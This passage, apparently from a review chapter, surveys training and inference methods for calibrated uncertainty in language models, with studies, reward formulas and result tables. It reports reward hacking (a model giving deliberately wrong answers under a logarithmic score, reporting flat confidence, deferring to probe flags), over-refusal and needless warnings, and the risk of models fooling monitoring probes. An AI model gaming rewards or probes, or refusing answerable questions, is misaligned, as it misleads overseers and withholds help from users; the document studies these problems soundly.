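*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) used simpler labels. Each base model answered every training question once. The training example then gave the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. Another variant replaced the answer with an expression of uncertainty.

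Zhang and colleagues tested the trained models, which had between 3 and 13 billion parameters, on three sets of questions that have no proper answer, for example because they mention invented concepts. The models declined 87% to 99% of these questions, while versions with ordinary training on the same material declined 1% to 35%. The paper calls refusal a "meta-skill" that carries over to other tasks. But a model that declined everything would score 100% on this test, so the result doesn't show that the models can tell which questions to decline.

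Another method adds an "I don't know" token to the vocabulary. In *I Don't Know* (2024), Cohen and colleagues continued training a model on ordinary text and encouraged it to put probability on this token where its predictions were uncertain. This requires no marked questions. However, a model is often uncertain only about how to phrase a fact, and warning readers about that would not help them.

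A model can also be trained to state its confidence as a number. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to solve elementary mathematics problems and state how confident it was in each answer. Its confidence was reasonably well calibrated, including on problem types that differed from those in training. Neither the token probabilities nor simple features such as the size of the integers could explain this performance.

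In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) had the original model answer each question and a copy with small trainable additions estimate whether the answer was correct. Training the copy on about 1,000 answers marked correct or incorrect beat simpler methods and worked almost as well as training it on 20,000. The gains became smaller after about 5,000. The estimate doesn't appear in the answer unless a developer adds it, so this method alone doesn't make the model speak less confidently.

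These methods date from 2022 to 2024, but researchers still use some of them. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) applied R-Tuning, chosen partly for its "broad adoption", to models that use retrieved documents.

### Warnings on right answers

A model can learn to refuse too often. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) identifies two causes. One is that questions with similar activations can have different labels. Suppose 100 training questions produce the same activations, and 60 of them are labeled with a refusal. The model minimizes its loss by giving refusal a probability of 60% on every question. A program that always picks the most likely response will then refuse all 100, including the 40 that the model could have answered. The other cause is that the model keeps learning during this training, so it may become able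 to answer a question whose label is still "I don't know".

*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) tested R-Tuning again on Llama 3.2 3B, with a special "I don't know" token after the answer in place of "I am unsure". The reader still sees the answer, so a token after a right answer is only a needless warning. With R-Tuning, the model put the token after 50% of its right answers to general questions, 75% of those to medical questions and 44% of those to science questions. These figures make the high refusal rates in the original study look much less impressive.

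The 2026 study proposes a method with graded labels. The base model answers each question five times, and another model judges the answers. If all five are wrong, the training example gets the "I don't know" token. The share of right answers $s$ also sets how much weight the example has in training:

$$w = \frac{5s+1}{6}$$

An example the model always gets right has a weight of 1, and one it never gets right has a weight of 1/6.

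The study reports needless warnings and the share of warnings that were justified. It does not report the share of wrong answers that got a warning, but that share follows from the other two figures and the accuracy. The table shows how often each method warned the reader.

| Questions | R-Tuning, right answers | R-Tuning, wrong answers | Graded method, right answers | Graded method, wrong answers |
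|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 50% | 90% | 11% | 56% |
| Medical | 75% | 90% | 22% | 51% |
| Science | 44% | 74% | 4% | 22% |

The graded method gave far fewer needless warnings but also missed many more errors, so much of the difference comes from warning less often. It was still better at telling right answers from wrong ones, though by less than the drop in needless warnings suggests. The sensitivity measure $d'$, which removes the effect of warning more or less often, rose from 1.25 to 1.37 on general questions, from 0.57 to 0.81 on medical questions and from 0.77 to 1.03 on science questions.

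How researchers mark answers also affects how often the model puts warnings on correct ones. With the graded method, 25% of the right answers to general questions carried warnings when the study required an exact match with the reference, compared with 11% when a model judged the answers. Exact matching marks a correct answer as wrong if it is worded differently, so the model learns to put warnings on facts it can state correctly. When checked against one person's judgments, exact matching agreed 63% of the time and the model judge agreed 93% of the time.

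The warning worked best after the answer, which fits Orgad and colleagues' finding that the signal is strongest at the exact answer. A model that has to refuse in its first word can use only what it has computed from the question. However, adding the warning, an "I don't know" token, to the training examples lowered Llama's average accuracy from 39.2% to 37.0% and Qwen2.5-3B's from 41.2% to 40.0%.

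The study also compared its method with SEAL, a 2025 successor to the dedicated-token approach. SEAL's accuracy was about four percentage points lower on two sets of questions from outside the training material. Part of that gap may come from the marking, which counted every SEAL response with the refusal token as wrong but gave the graded method credit for a right answer followed by a warning.

### A failed prediction and a later repair

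Cacioli tried to teach Gemma 3 4B to state a graded confidence. Before measuring the model's baseline, Cacioli registered the method and a prediction that training would raise the AUROC of the stated confidence on new trivia questions. The model first answered 2,000 training questions ten times each. Cacioli then set a target confidence for each question based on the number of right answers, from 5% for none to 95% for ten.

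Each training example paired this confidence with the model's most frequent answer. The registered method kept only the 1,107 questions where that answer was right, to avoid training on wrong answers. The prediction failed, with AUROC falling from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. The model stated near-maximum confidence 98.4% of the time.

The filter removed all 729 questions that the model never got right, which were the main examples of low confidence. Almost every remaining target was high, so the model could do well in training by stating 95% confidence for every question.

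Cacioli then put the other 893 questions back and trained the model again. The AUROC was 0.774, higher than the 0.701 for the entropy of the token probabilities. A control trained on the same answers, but with the confidence targets shuffled between questions, scored 0.501, so the improvement depended on matching the right confidence to each question. The size of the improvement is unclear, because the two AUROCs differ by 0.220 but the paper gives the paired improvement as 0.168, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.132 to 0.203.

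The repaired model almost always stated a confidence of either 5% (494 answers) or 95% (498 answers). It was right on 22.3% of the first group and 77.1% of the second, which implies an ECE of about 0.18. The training questions were similarly lopsided, as the model had got either none or all of its ten attempts right on 85% of them. Accuracy was still about 7.5 percentage points below the baseline, so training had changed the answers as well as the confidence.

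The targets measure the share of the model's answers that are right, which requires an answer key. Cacioli describes the result as distilling the model's self-consistency into words, but ten identical wrong answers are perfectly consistent and still get a target of 5%. The AUROC of 0.999 that the paper gives for ten samples also depends on the key, so a user couldn't reach it by sampling alone. The targets are closer to those for P(IK), which Kadavath and colleagues also based on the share of right answers.

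The repair was an exploratory change made after the registered test had failed, and it was tried on one small model with one training run. Still, it shows that 2,000 marked questions can make this model's stated confidence far more informative. The AUROC of 0.774 is close to the 0.805 of Cacioli's primary probe, which used the same 2,000 questions to read the original activations. This would be expected if training connected a readable internal signal to the model's stated confidence. But both a probe and a trained model can also rely on cues about which questions are hard.

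### An existing signal or cues about difficulty

Testing the model on new subjects can help show whether it relies on a general signal of being wrong or on cues specific to the training questions, since only the general signal should still help there. A failure to transfer is more informative than a success, because some superficial cues, such as an obscure name, may predict errors in many subjects.

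Zhang and colleagues tested R-Tuning on subjects left out of training, measuring how well confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones. R-Tuning beat ordinary training in four of six comparisons and did worse in two. Cacioli's repaired model had an AUROC of 0.774 on trivia and 0.616 on MMLU, up from 0.535 before training.

That MMLU result is hard to interpret because accuracy also rose, from 54.2% to 77.4%. Training on 2,000 trivia questions is unlikely to have taught the model that much about other subjects. It did change the format of the answers, and the control with shuffled confidence produced a readable answer to only 66 of 498 questions. The improvement may come partly from the model learning to state its answers in a usable form.

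The graded method transferred better. On two new sets of questions, it put warnings on 20% and 17% of the right answers and about 55% and 54% of the wrong ones (the latter two inferred from the published figures). It performed similarly on general questions from the training material. However, the new sets include questions with no answer, and the model might recognize some of these from their wording.

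*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* also compares answers to the same questions with and without a paragraph of relevant information in the prompt. With the paragraph, needless warnings on general questions fell from 11.4% of right answers to 3.5%. The warnings therefore don't depend only on the question's wording, although the model might have become more confident whenever it saw any paragraph.

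Kapoor and colleagues tested the role of difficulty more directly. They kept the labels for the model's real answers but replaced the answers with wrong options. The labels then had no connection to the answers, so training could teach only which questions the model tended to get wrong. The resulting estimates were about as good as those from a probe on unchanged activations, but clearly worse than estimates trained on the real answers. So cues in the question explain part of the result, and the match between question and answer explains more.

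But an estimate of whether an answer is correct can use the answer without relying on anything private to the model that gave it. Kapoor and colleagues found that Mistral 7B could learn to judge LLaMA-2 7B's answers better than LLaMA-2 7B could learn to judge its own. Kadavath and colleagues had earlier found a small advantage for self-prediction in the two models they compared. One explanation for the newer result is that Mistral was the stronger model and could more easily recognize a wrong answer, whichever model gave it.

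A simpler comparison is also evidence against a signal specific to the answering model. Kapoor and colleagues trained classifiers on sentence embeddings, which are vectors from a separate network that represent a text's meaning. These classifiers did about as well as probes on the answering model's activations. The separate network has no access to the answering model's internal uncertainty, so the classifiers must be using information in the questions and answers.

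Kapoor and colleagues also found that a probe on unchanged activations was not enough for good results on open-ended questions. The estimates improved when training could alter the network's internal features, which suggests that training did more than connect an existing signal to the output. However, their probe read only the last layer, and Orgad and colleagues usually found the strongest signal in middle and later layers. A better-placed probe might have narrowed the gap between the two methods.

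The small number of examples is therefore weaker evidence for premise 5 than it first appears. A thousand marked answers is very little compared with the first stage of training, but it is enough to train a fairly good new classifier. Ferrando and colleagues provide more direct evidence of reuse: the directions they found in the base version of Gemma 2 also controlled refusals in the assistant. But those directions track whether a name is familiar, so they would not distinguish a question about Hašek's team from one about how many Stanley Cups he won.

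## Rewarding accurate statements of confidence

A developer who teaches confidence by example has to choose a target confidence for every training question, and the model learns any errors in those targets. Reinforcement learning doesn't need the targets. The model writes an answer and a confidence, a program checks the answer, and a formula computes a reward from the confidence and the result of the check. With a suitable formula, the model's average reward is highest when its confidence matches its accuracy, even though nobody knows the correct confidence for any one question.

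### A reward that includes the confidence

Developers usually train models to reason with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A right answer then earns 1 whether the model calls it certain or a guess, so nothing in this reward keeps the stated confidence accurate. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted a penalty based on the Brier score:

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

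Here $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if wrong, and $q$ is the stated confidence. A right answer with 90% confidence scores 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. A wrong answer scores −0.81 with 90% confidence but only −0.01 with 10%.

Suppose an answer has a chance $p$ of being right. The average reward for stating $q$ is

$$p\bigl[1-(1-q)^2\bigr] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when $q = p$ and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Its average reward is then $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If one candidate answer has an 80% chance of being right and another has a 50% chance, the first has an average reward of 0.64 and the second 0.25.

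The bonus for a right answer has to be large enough that a model can't earn more by answering wrongly on purpose. If the bonus were only 0.5, the best average reward would be $p^2 - 0.5p$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below 50%. A model with a 40% chance of being right could then do better by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence, which earns zero. Damani and colleagues proved that a bonus of 1 prevents this for the Brier score.

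### When a wrong answer pays

Other scoring rules also reward accurate probabilities, but some of them make deliberate mistakes profitable. The logarithmic score adds $\ln q$ to the reward for a right answer and $\ln(1-q)$ to the reward for a wrong one. With a bonus of 1 for being right, a model that states its true chance earns on average

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

An answer that has a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, stated with 0% confidence, earns 0. The table compares the best average reward under three formulas.

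| Chance of being right | Brier score with bonus | Logarithmic score with bonus | Brier score without bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 27% | 0.07 | −0.31 | −0.20 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 | −0.25 |
| 65% | 0.42 | 0.00 | −0.23 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.30 | −0.16 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With the logarithmic score, a deliberately wrong answer scores higher on average than an honest attempt whenever the attempt's chance of being right is below about 65%. No fixed bonus for correct answers removes this problem completely, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit.

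Damani and colleagues tested this with a guessing game. The model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. When trained with the logarithmic score, the model learned to give the invalid answer almost every time, so its calibration was nearly perfect and its accuracy was zero. With the Brier score, it made valid predictions, and 34.4% of them were right.

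The game made the trick unusually easy to find, since the prompt offered the invalid answer. When the researchers used the logarithmic score to train a model on ordinary factual questions, the model didn't collapse. Its accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for a model trained with the Brier score.

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, used a logarithmic reward without this risk. Llama 3 8B first answered a trivia question. The researchers then treated the answer as fixed and trained only the tokens that stated the confidence, on a scale from 0 to 10, so the model couldn't raise its reward by giving a worse answer. They kept the confidence slightly away from 0 and 1, where the logarithm would be infinite.

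Before this training, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.586, while agreement between repeated answers had one of 0.821. Agreement was therefore a much better guide to whether an answer was correct. Bani-Harouni and colleagues report that training substantially improved calibration, including on tasks the model hadn't trained on. The drawback is that the answers are held fixed during training, so they can't improve.

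### Results with the combined reward

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often be uncertain. In each response, the model reasoned in writing, answered, discussed what might be wrong with the answer, and stated its confidence. The table compares this method with others on HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present and on six other sets of questions.

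| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, other sets | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, with answer-token probabilities as confidence | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| The same, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
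| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The model trained only for correctness had learned to report near-certainty in every answer. Its measured ECE was 0.37 on HotpotQA and 0.46 on the other sets, the same as if it had stated 100% confidence every time. It looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, one of the other sets, because about 90% of its answers there happened to be right.

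The combined reward removed most of the miscalibration and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On HotpotQA, however, the token probabilities of the model trained only for correctness still ranked answers slightly better than the confidence stated by the model trained with the combined reward. Much of the useful information was already in the correctness-trained model's outputs, and the combined reward trained a model to state comparable information in words.

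The ECE of 0.21 on the other sets is still high. The confidence was also not fully coherent in the sense that Herrmann and Levinstein require of beliefs. When the model gave several incompatible answers to a HotpotQA question, its confidence in them added up to about 100%, as it should, but on other sets the total was often above 100%.

The reward contributed far more to the improvement than prompting the model to discuss its uncertainty in writing. When Damani and colleagues told the trained model to skip this discussion, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. When they asked the model rewarded only for correctness to write one, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

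Results on mathematics were similar. The ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10, and accuracy barely changed. The improvement was smaller for a newer model, Qwen3-8B. Its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.23 with the combined reward and 0.36 with the reward for correctness only, and its AUROC was 0.58 compared with 0.53.

### Calibrated words without the earlier signal

A reward based on outcomes could improve a model's calibration without connecting its stated confidence to the signal that probes find in its activations. The model might learn its average accuracy and state that every time, or it might learn which kinds of question it usually gets wrong and state lower confidence on those.

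The formula favors a better signal, but the extra reward can be small. In the earlier example with ten answers, lowering a flat 90% to a flat 60% produced about two thirds of the improvement in the Brier score, and telling the better answers from the worse ones produced the rest. A model can therefore get most of the available reward just by stating lower confidence in every answer.

Something close to this happened in one of Damani and colleagues' comparisons. They trained the correctness-only model further, with the Brier score as the only reward, applied only to its discussion of uncertainty and its stated confidence. The resulting model was right 62.0% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.24, about what it would have got by stating 62% confidence in every answer. Its AUROC was 0.53, so its confidence contained almost no information about which answers were right. The combined reward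 did better, with a Brier score of 0.21, but most of its improvement over the correctness-only model (0.37) could have come from lowering the overall level of confidence.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, found a larger effect with the same formula, which they write as $2q - q^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one. Training reduced the ECE from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose slightly, to 35.8%. Stating 35.8% confidence for every answer would give a Brier score of 0.23, so the trained model's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The questions came from several datasets, some harder than others, so the model may have done this partly by recognizing which dataset a question belonged to.

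Guo and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the network. They used the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations directly into token scores to show what the model would write if it stopped there. In the original model, most of the probability ended up on high confidence digits whether the answer was right or wrong. After training, the late layers shifted probability towards low digits for many wrong answers. The activations otherwise kept much the same structure, and they conclude that training sharpened a confidence signal the model already had.

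This fits premise 5, but the late layers could instead have learned to use cues about how hard a question is. The separate classifier in Damani and colleagues' table shows how informative such cues can be. It saw only the question and the written solution, yet its AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.66, close to the 0.69 of the model's own confidence. On the other datasets, the model's own confidence was clearly better, at 0.68 compared with 0.58. The researchers suggest that one possible reason is that the model can draw on the representations it used to find the answer, which would favor the explanation that it uses an existing internal signal.

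A more direct test would use a probe to find the direction that predicts correctness in the original model, then remove that direction from the trained model's activations. If the trained model's stated confidence still follows its accuracy, it must have learned to use another source of information.

### Rewards for declining and for warnings

A developer may only want the model to decline when it is likely to be wrong. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. By Kalai and colleagues' formula, answering then has a higher expected reward than declining only if the chance of being right is above 50%.

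The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), explains why the middle value matters. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same question and compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. Suppose a group consists of one wrong answer and one "I don't know". If both get a reward of −1, both have an $A_i$ of 0, so training favors neither. With the three-valued reward, the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so "I don't know" gets an $A_i$ of +1 and the wrong answer gets −1.

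If the group also contains a right answer, and everything else earns −1, training discourages "I don't know" exactly as strongly as the wrong answer. This happens on every question the model sometimes gets right, and training on questions it always gets wrong never encourages declining. In the experiments, this two-valued reward soon almost eliminated declining.

The table shows averages for Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of questions, with no documents for the model to consult. The last column covers responses that were neither right nor wrong.

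| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Two-valued reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Three-valued reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Wei and colleagues use the name R-Tuning for a version trained on examples to write "I don't know" to questions the original model had failed 256 times. It declined about as often as the model trained with the three-valued reward, but it was right on only 37% of the questions it answered, compared with 60% for the other model. For this model, reinforcement learning worked much better than examples for teaching it which questions to answer, how to find the right answers, or both.

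Compared with the two-valued reward, Wei and colleagues' method reduced the share of right answers by 5.7 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 42.8 points. The tradeoff was less favorable with retrieved documents in the prompt, where right answers fell by 7.8 points and wrong answers by 28.9. Wei and colleagues summarize their results with a "truthfulness" score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. They also used this quantity as the reward, so we should expect their method to do well on it.

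Learning when to decline doesn't teach a model to state its confidence accurately. Damani and colleagues trained one version with rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, which also puts the threshold at 50%. They then told it never to decline and asked how confident it was, as a number. Its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31, only slightly better than the 0.37 for the model trained for correctness. Under this kind of reward, the best choice depends only on whether confidence is above or below the threshold, so training doesn't teach the model to distinguish 60% from 95%.

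Guo and colleagues tried something between declining and a number. Their model could write a marker for uncertainty at any point in its reasoning and carry on. A right answer earned 5 without the marker and 3.5 with it, and a wrong answer earned −2 without the marker and 0 with it. If $p$ is the chance of being right, leaving out the marker pays when

$$5p - 2(1-p) > 3.5p$$

which means $p$ has to be above about 57%. The share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. Accuracy also rose, from 17.7% to 28.5% across six sets of questions, but part of that was probably formatting. The original model had completed the required answer line only 59% of the time, and the trained one almost always did.

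Unlike the training for stated confidence, this training changed the network's late layers considerably. Guo and colleagues take this to mean that the model had to learn a new way of signaling. So the amount of training needed to get an existing signal into the text may vary greatly with the form a developer wants it to take.

### Long answers and the people who read them

A biography of several paragraphs has no single chance of being right, and a percentage after every sentence would be tiresome to read. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) judges such a text by how well it helps someone forecast the answer to a related question. The model writes a text $z$ in reply to an open request. A reader then uses it to give a probability to each possible answer to a question $x$, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer:

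$$R = \ln f(y \mid x, z)$$

Here $f$ is the reader's forecast and $y$ is now the right answer. Suppose a text wrongly says that Dominik Hašek won four Stanley Cups. A reader who believes it might assign a probability of only 1% to the right answer, two, for a reward of −4.6. If the text instead says "perhaps four, though I'm not certain", the reader might assign 20% to two, and the reward rises to −1.6. A text that plainly says two would get a reward close to 0.

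This logarithmic reward doesn't encourage deliberate mistakes. In the earlier case, the model forecast whether its own answer was right, so it could make the forecast easy by choosing an answer that was sure to be wrong. Here the number of Stanley Cups doesn't depend on what the model writes, so a useless text leaves the reader guessing and earns a poor reward.

Training needs far more forecasts than people can make, so a language model simulates the reader. The method then trains a two-part surrogate for this simulated reader, with one part extracting possible answers from the text and the other assigning them probabilities. Because the wording is calibrated for the simulated reader, people's forecasts could still be poor if they interpret "perhaps" differently.

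### Using probes as the reward

All of these rewards require knowing the right answer. For a long text, that means checking dozens of claims, often with web searches. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes to replace most of that checking when training Gemma-3-12B-IT, a post-trained model from Google. The study comes from Goodfire, the interpretability company that also produced Sarfati and colleagues' forecasting study.

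They first had the model write long answers on subjects such as law, medicine and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, extracted about five million claims from them and checked these on the web. It found 65.5% supported and 22.9% unsupported, and couldn't decide on the rest. The researchers then trained four probes on Gemma's activations to reproduce different parts of this grading:

| Probe | What it predicts |
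|---|---|
| Localization | Which tokens form a claim that someone could check |
| Classification | Whether the claim is unsupported |
| Correction | Whether a correction fixes the claim without adding a new error |
| Retraction | Whether a retraction withdraws the part that was wrong |

These are small networks with attention, so they are more complex than the linear probes in most of the earlier studies. The classification probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on separate claims labeled by Gemini.

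During training, the first two probes scan the model's answer. When they flag a claim, the model receives a separate prompt in which a grader has questioned that part of a student's text. The model then continues the text with a sentence that maintains, retracts, or corrects the claim. Calling the author a student may help, since Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are less confident in an answer that doesn't appear to be their own.

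The correction or retraction probe then scores the new sentence, and this score is the main part of the reward. Good corrections can earn more than good retractions because correcting is harder. The original Gemma also checks that the sentence is readable and specific. The researchers estimate that computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, and that it would have cost about $344,000 if Gemini had graded every sentence.

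The two reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the new sentence, so only a change in the text can change the score. If the probes read the activations of the model in training, that model could learn to produce activations that score well without writing anything better.

### What the 58% is made of

Prasad and colleagues report that their full system makes 58% fewer unsupported claims than the original model. In this system, the probes keep running after training and choose the best of 32 attempts at each correction. The counts below are averages over their three runs.

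| Stage | Unsupported claims per answer | Contribution to the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model on its own | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained model, with corrections placed in the text | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After counting what the corrections resolved | 7.4 | 13 points |

The trained model on its own accounts for 10 points. It made as many claims per answer as before, about 63, so it hadn't just become vaguer. Even this improvement in ordinary answers is notable, because the reward applied only to corrections. But someone who used the model without the probes would still see almost 16 unsupported claims per answer.

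The largest part, 35 points, comes from placing corrections and retractions in the text while the model is still writing it. The model then makes fewer unsupported claims in the rest of the answer. It also makes fewer claims overall, about 59 instead of 63, but that change is too small to explain the fall in unsupported claims. Prasad and colleagues suggest that having its own corrections in the text makes the model more cautious.

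Much of this effect doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning. The original model already made about 31% fewer unsupported claims with the same probes and the corrections it wrote without that training placed in the text. Training and choosing between 32 attempts account for the rest of the 58% reduction.

The direct effect of the corrections is 13 points. The probes flagged 56% of the unsupported claims. Of these, the model properly corrected 22%, retracted 36%, and handled the other 42% badly. The 13 points already include a deduction for the supported claims that the probes flagged by mistake, of which there was nearly one per answer.

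Before training, the model maintained between 29% and 44% of these wrongly flagged claims, and afterwards it maintained almost none. Maintaining a claim earned no reward, while any acceptable correction or retraction earned at least a little, so the model learned to go along with the flag instead of judging whether the claim was wrong. In the finished system, the probes mostly determine which claims to doubt, and the model writes the corrections and retractions.

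One comparison bears more directly on whether Gemma can report what its activations contain. For each flagged claim, the researchers sampled 256 possible corrections from the original model, then selected one using either the reward probes or Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10. Selecting with the probes, which use Gemma's activations, produced a good sentence nearly 15 percentage points more often than selecting with its ratings, which supports premises 2 and 3. But the probes were trained on more than 600,000 graded examples, and Gemma had no such training in rating the sentences.

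### Whether the probe stays reliable

A probe's score approximates the judgment of a more careful grader. When training rewards a high score, the model may learn to raise it in ways the grader wouldn't approve of, making the probe a worse guide to whether the text is right. Any reward that only approximates its goal carries this risk, but it matters more for a probe because developers also use probes to monitor finished models.

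This experiment shows little sign of it. Gemini judged that the model, with one attempt per claim, dealt properly with 17% of the correctly flagged claims before training and 52% afterwards. The reward probes also selected good corrections equally well whether they used the trained model's activations or the frozen copy's. The two probes that flag claims, which were not used to score the sentences, caught 62% of unsupported claims before training and 61% afterwards.

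However, Gemini graded both the training data for the probes and the final results, so an error that Gemini makes consistently would go unnoticed. Prasad and colleagues checked some of the grades by hand, which reduces this concern. They also accept that the frozen copy might not be enough if training ran longer than their 360 steps. A developer who rewards a model with a probe therefore needs another check on the results, such as having people or a different grader examine a sample of the claims.

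## Using the signal while the answer is generated

Developers can also use the internal signal without changing a model's weights. A program measures the signal for each question, then withholds the answer, changes how confident it sounds, changes its content, or shows the measurement beside it. Some methods need access to the model's activations, and others need many extra runs.

### Declining below a threshold

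The simplest program compares a score with a threshold. The score can come from a probe or from the agreement between repeated samples. If the score is too low, the program replies "I don't know", searches the web, or passes the question to a person.

In the earlier example with ten answers, four of the five answers with 80% confidence were right, and so were two of the five with 40%. A threshold of 60% keeps only the first group. Accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, but the user gets half as many answers and loses two correct ones.

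If the score is a calibrated probability, the threshold can be calculated from the penalty for a wrong answer, as in Kalai and colleagues' formula. Most scores aren't calibrated, but conformal methods work with any score because they choose the threshold using questions with known answers.

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, tested this on Gemini Pro, a Google model from 2023. For each question, they took the model's default answer and sampled ten more. The model then estimated how many of the ten meant the same as the default answer, and this estimate was the score. For each possible threshold, they counted the wrong answers $k$ that the program would still give on $n$ calibration questions. They chose the lowest threshold for which

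$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the highest error rate the developer will accept. With 99 calibration questions and an $\alpha$ of 10%, the program may let through at most nine wrong answers. The extra 1 in the numerator treats the next question as if the program will get it wrong. This makes the bound hold on average over the calibration sets a developer might have drawn, though not for every single set.

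Small calibration sets make the rule very strict. With 15 calibration questions, the left side is at least 1/16, or about 6%, even if the program gives no wrong answers. In the experiments with a 5% bound, the method therefore declined every question when it had 10 or 15 calibration questions.

The guarantee requires the calibration questions and the new question to be exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally likely. This holds if all the questions are random draws from the same source, but not if a developer calibrates on trivia and users then ask about medicine. Even with exchangeable questions, the guarantee only bounds the average error rate over the whole mix, so the rate on one subject can be much higher. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) combines conformal abstention with adversarial bandits, a framework for learning from partial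 feedback without assuming that questions come from a fixed source.

### What the bound counts

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues put an upper limit on the share of all questions that get a wrong answer, not on the share of given answers that are wrong. When the program in the ten-answer example declines the five low-confidence answers, one of the five it still gives is wrong. That is 10% of all the questions but 20% of the answers the user sees.

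The difference mattered on TriviaQA. The table shows the results with 800 calibration questions, and its last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Bound | Questions declined | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Wrong answers, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11.5% | 14.2% | 16% |
| 10% | 65.3% | 7.1% | 20% |

The program met the stricter bound by declining far more questions, but the answers it still gave were no more reliable. When the score was a simple count of matching samples, the program declined every question under the 10% bound. Apparently, even the answers that matched all ten samples included too many consistent errors, which sampling can't detect.

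The method worked better on Temporal Sequences, puzzles about when a person could have visited a place. Tightening the bound from 10% to 5% lowered the error rate among the answers given from about 9% to 5%, and the program declined 33% of the questions. When it used the probability of the whole answer as the score, it had to decline 61% to meet the same bound. Answers to these puzzles are often long, so their probability depends heavily on the wording.

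A conformal bound is therefore weak evidence that the score is useful. The method can produce a valid bound even from a useless score, but the program then has to decline many questions it would have answered correctly. The bound also covers only the model's own answers. If the program searches the web instead of declining, the developer has to measure the errors in the search results separately.

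### Prompts that ask for doubt

Declining to answer withholds information that a reader could have used if it came with a warning. Several methods instead keep the answer and change the confidence the model expresses. Prompting is the easiest to try because it works on commercial models that return only text.

Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SteerConf*, ask each question under five instructions, from very cautious to very confident. Each run produces an answer and a confidence. They then combine the five runs:

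$$c = \mu \cdot \kappa_{\text{ans}} \cdot \frac{1}{1+\sigma/\mu}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the five confidence values, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, and $\kappa_{\text{ans}}$ is the share of runs that gave the most common answer. Suppose the confidence values are 40%, 60%, 80%, 90% and 100%, and four of the five answers agree. The mean is 74% and the standard deviation is 21.5 points, so the last factor is 0.77 and the result is 0.74 × 0.8 × 0.77, or about 46%. If the stated confidence hardly changes with the instructions, the last factor stays near 1.

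SteerConf's most cautious instruction tells the model to "tend to give low confidence on almost all of the answers", according to *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026), which uses SteerConf as a baseline. When GPT-3.5 counted objects, this instruction alone raised the AUROC by 29%, even though it contains no information about the question. Answers with a stated confidence of 100% were right about half the time without the instruction and about 90% of the time with it. Lowering every rating equally would not have made the ratings better at ranking answers, so the model evidently lowered its confidence more on the answers it got wrong.

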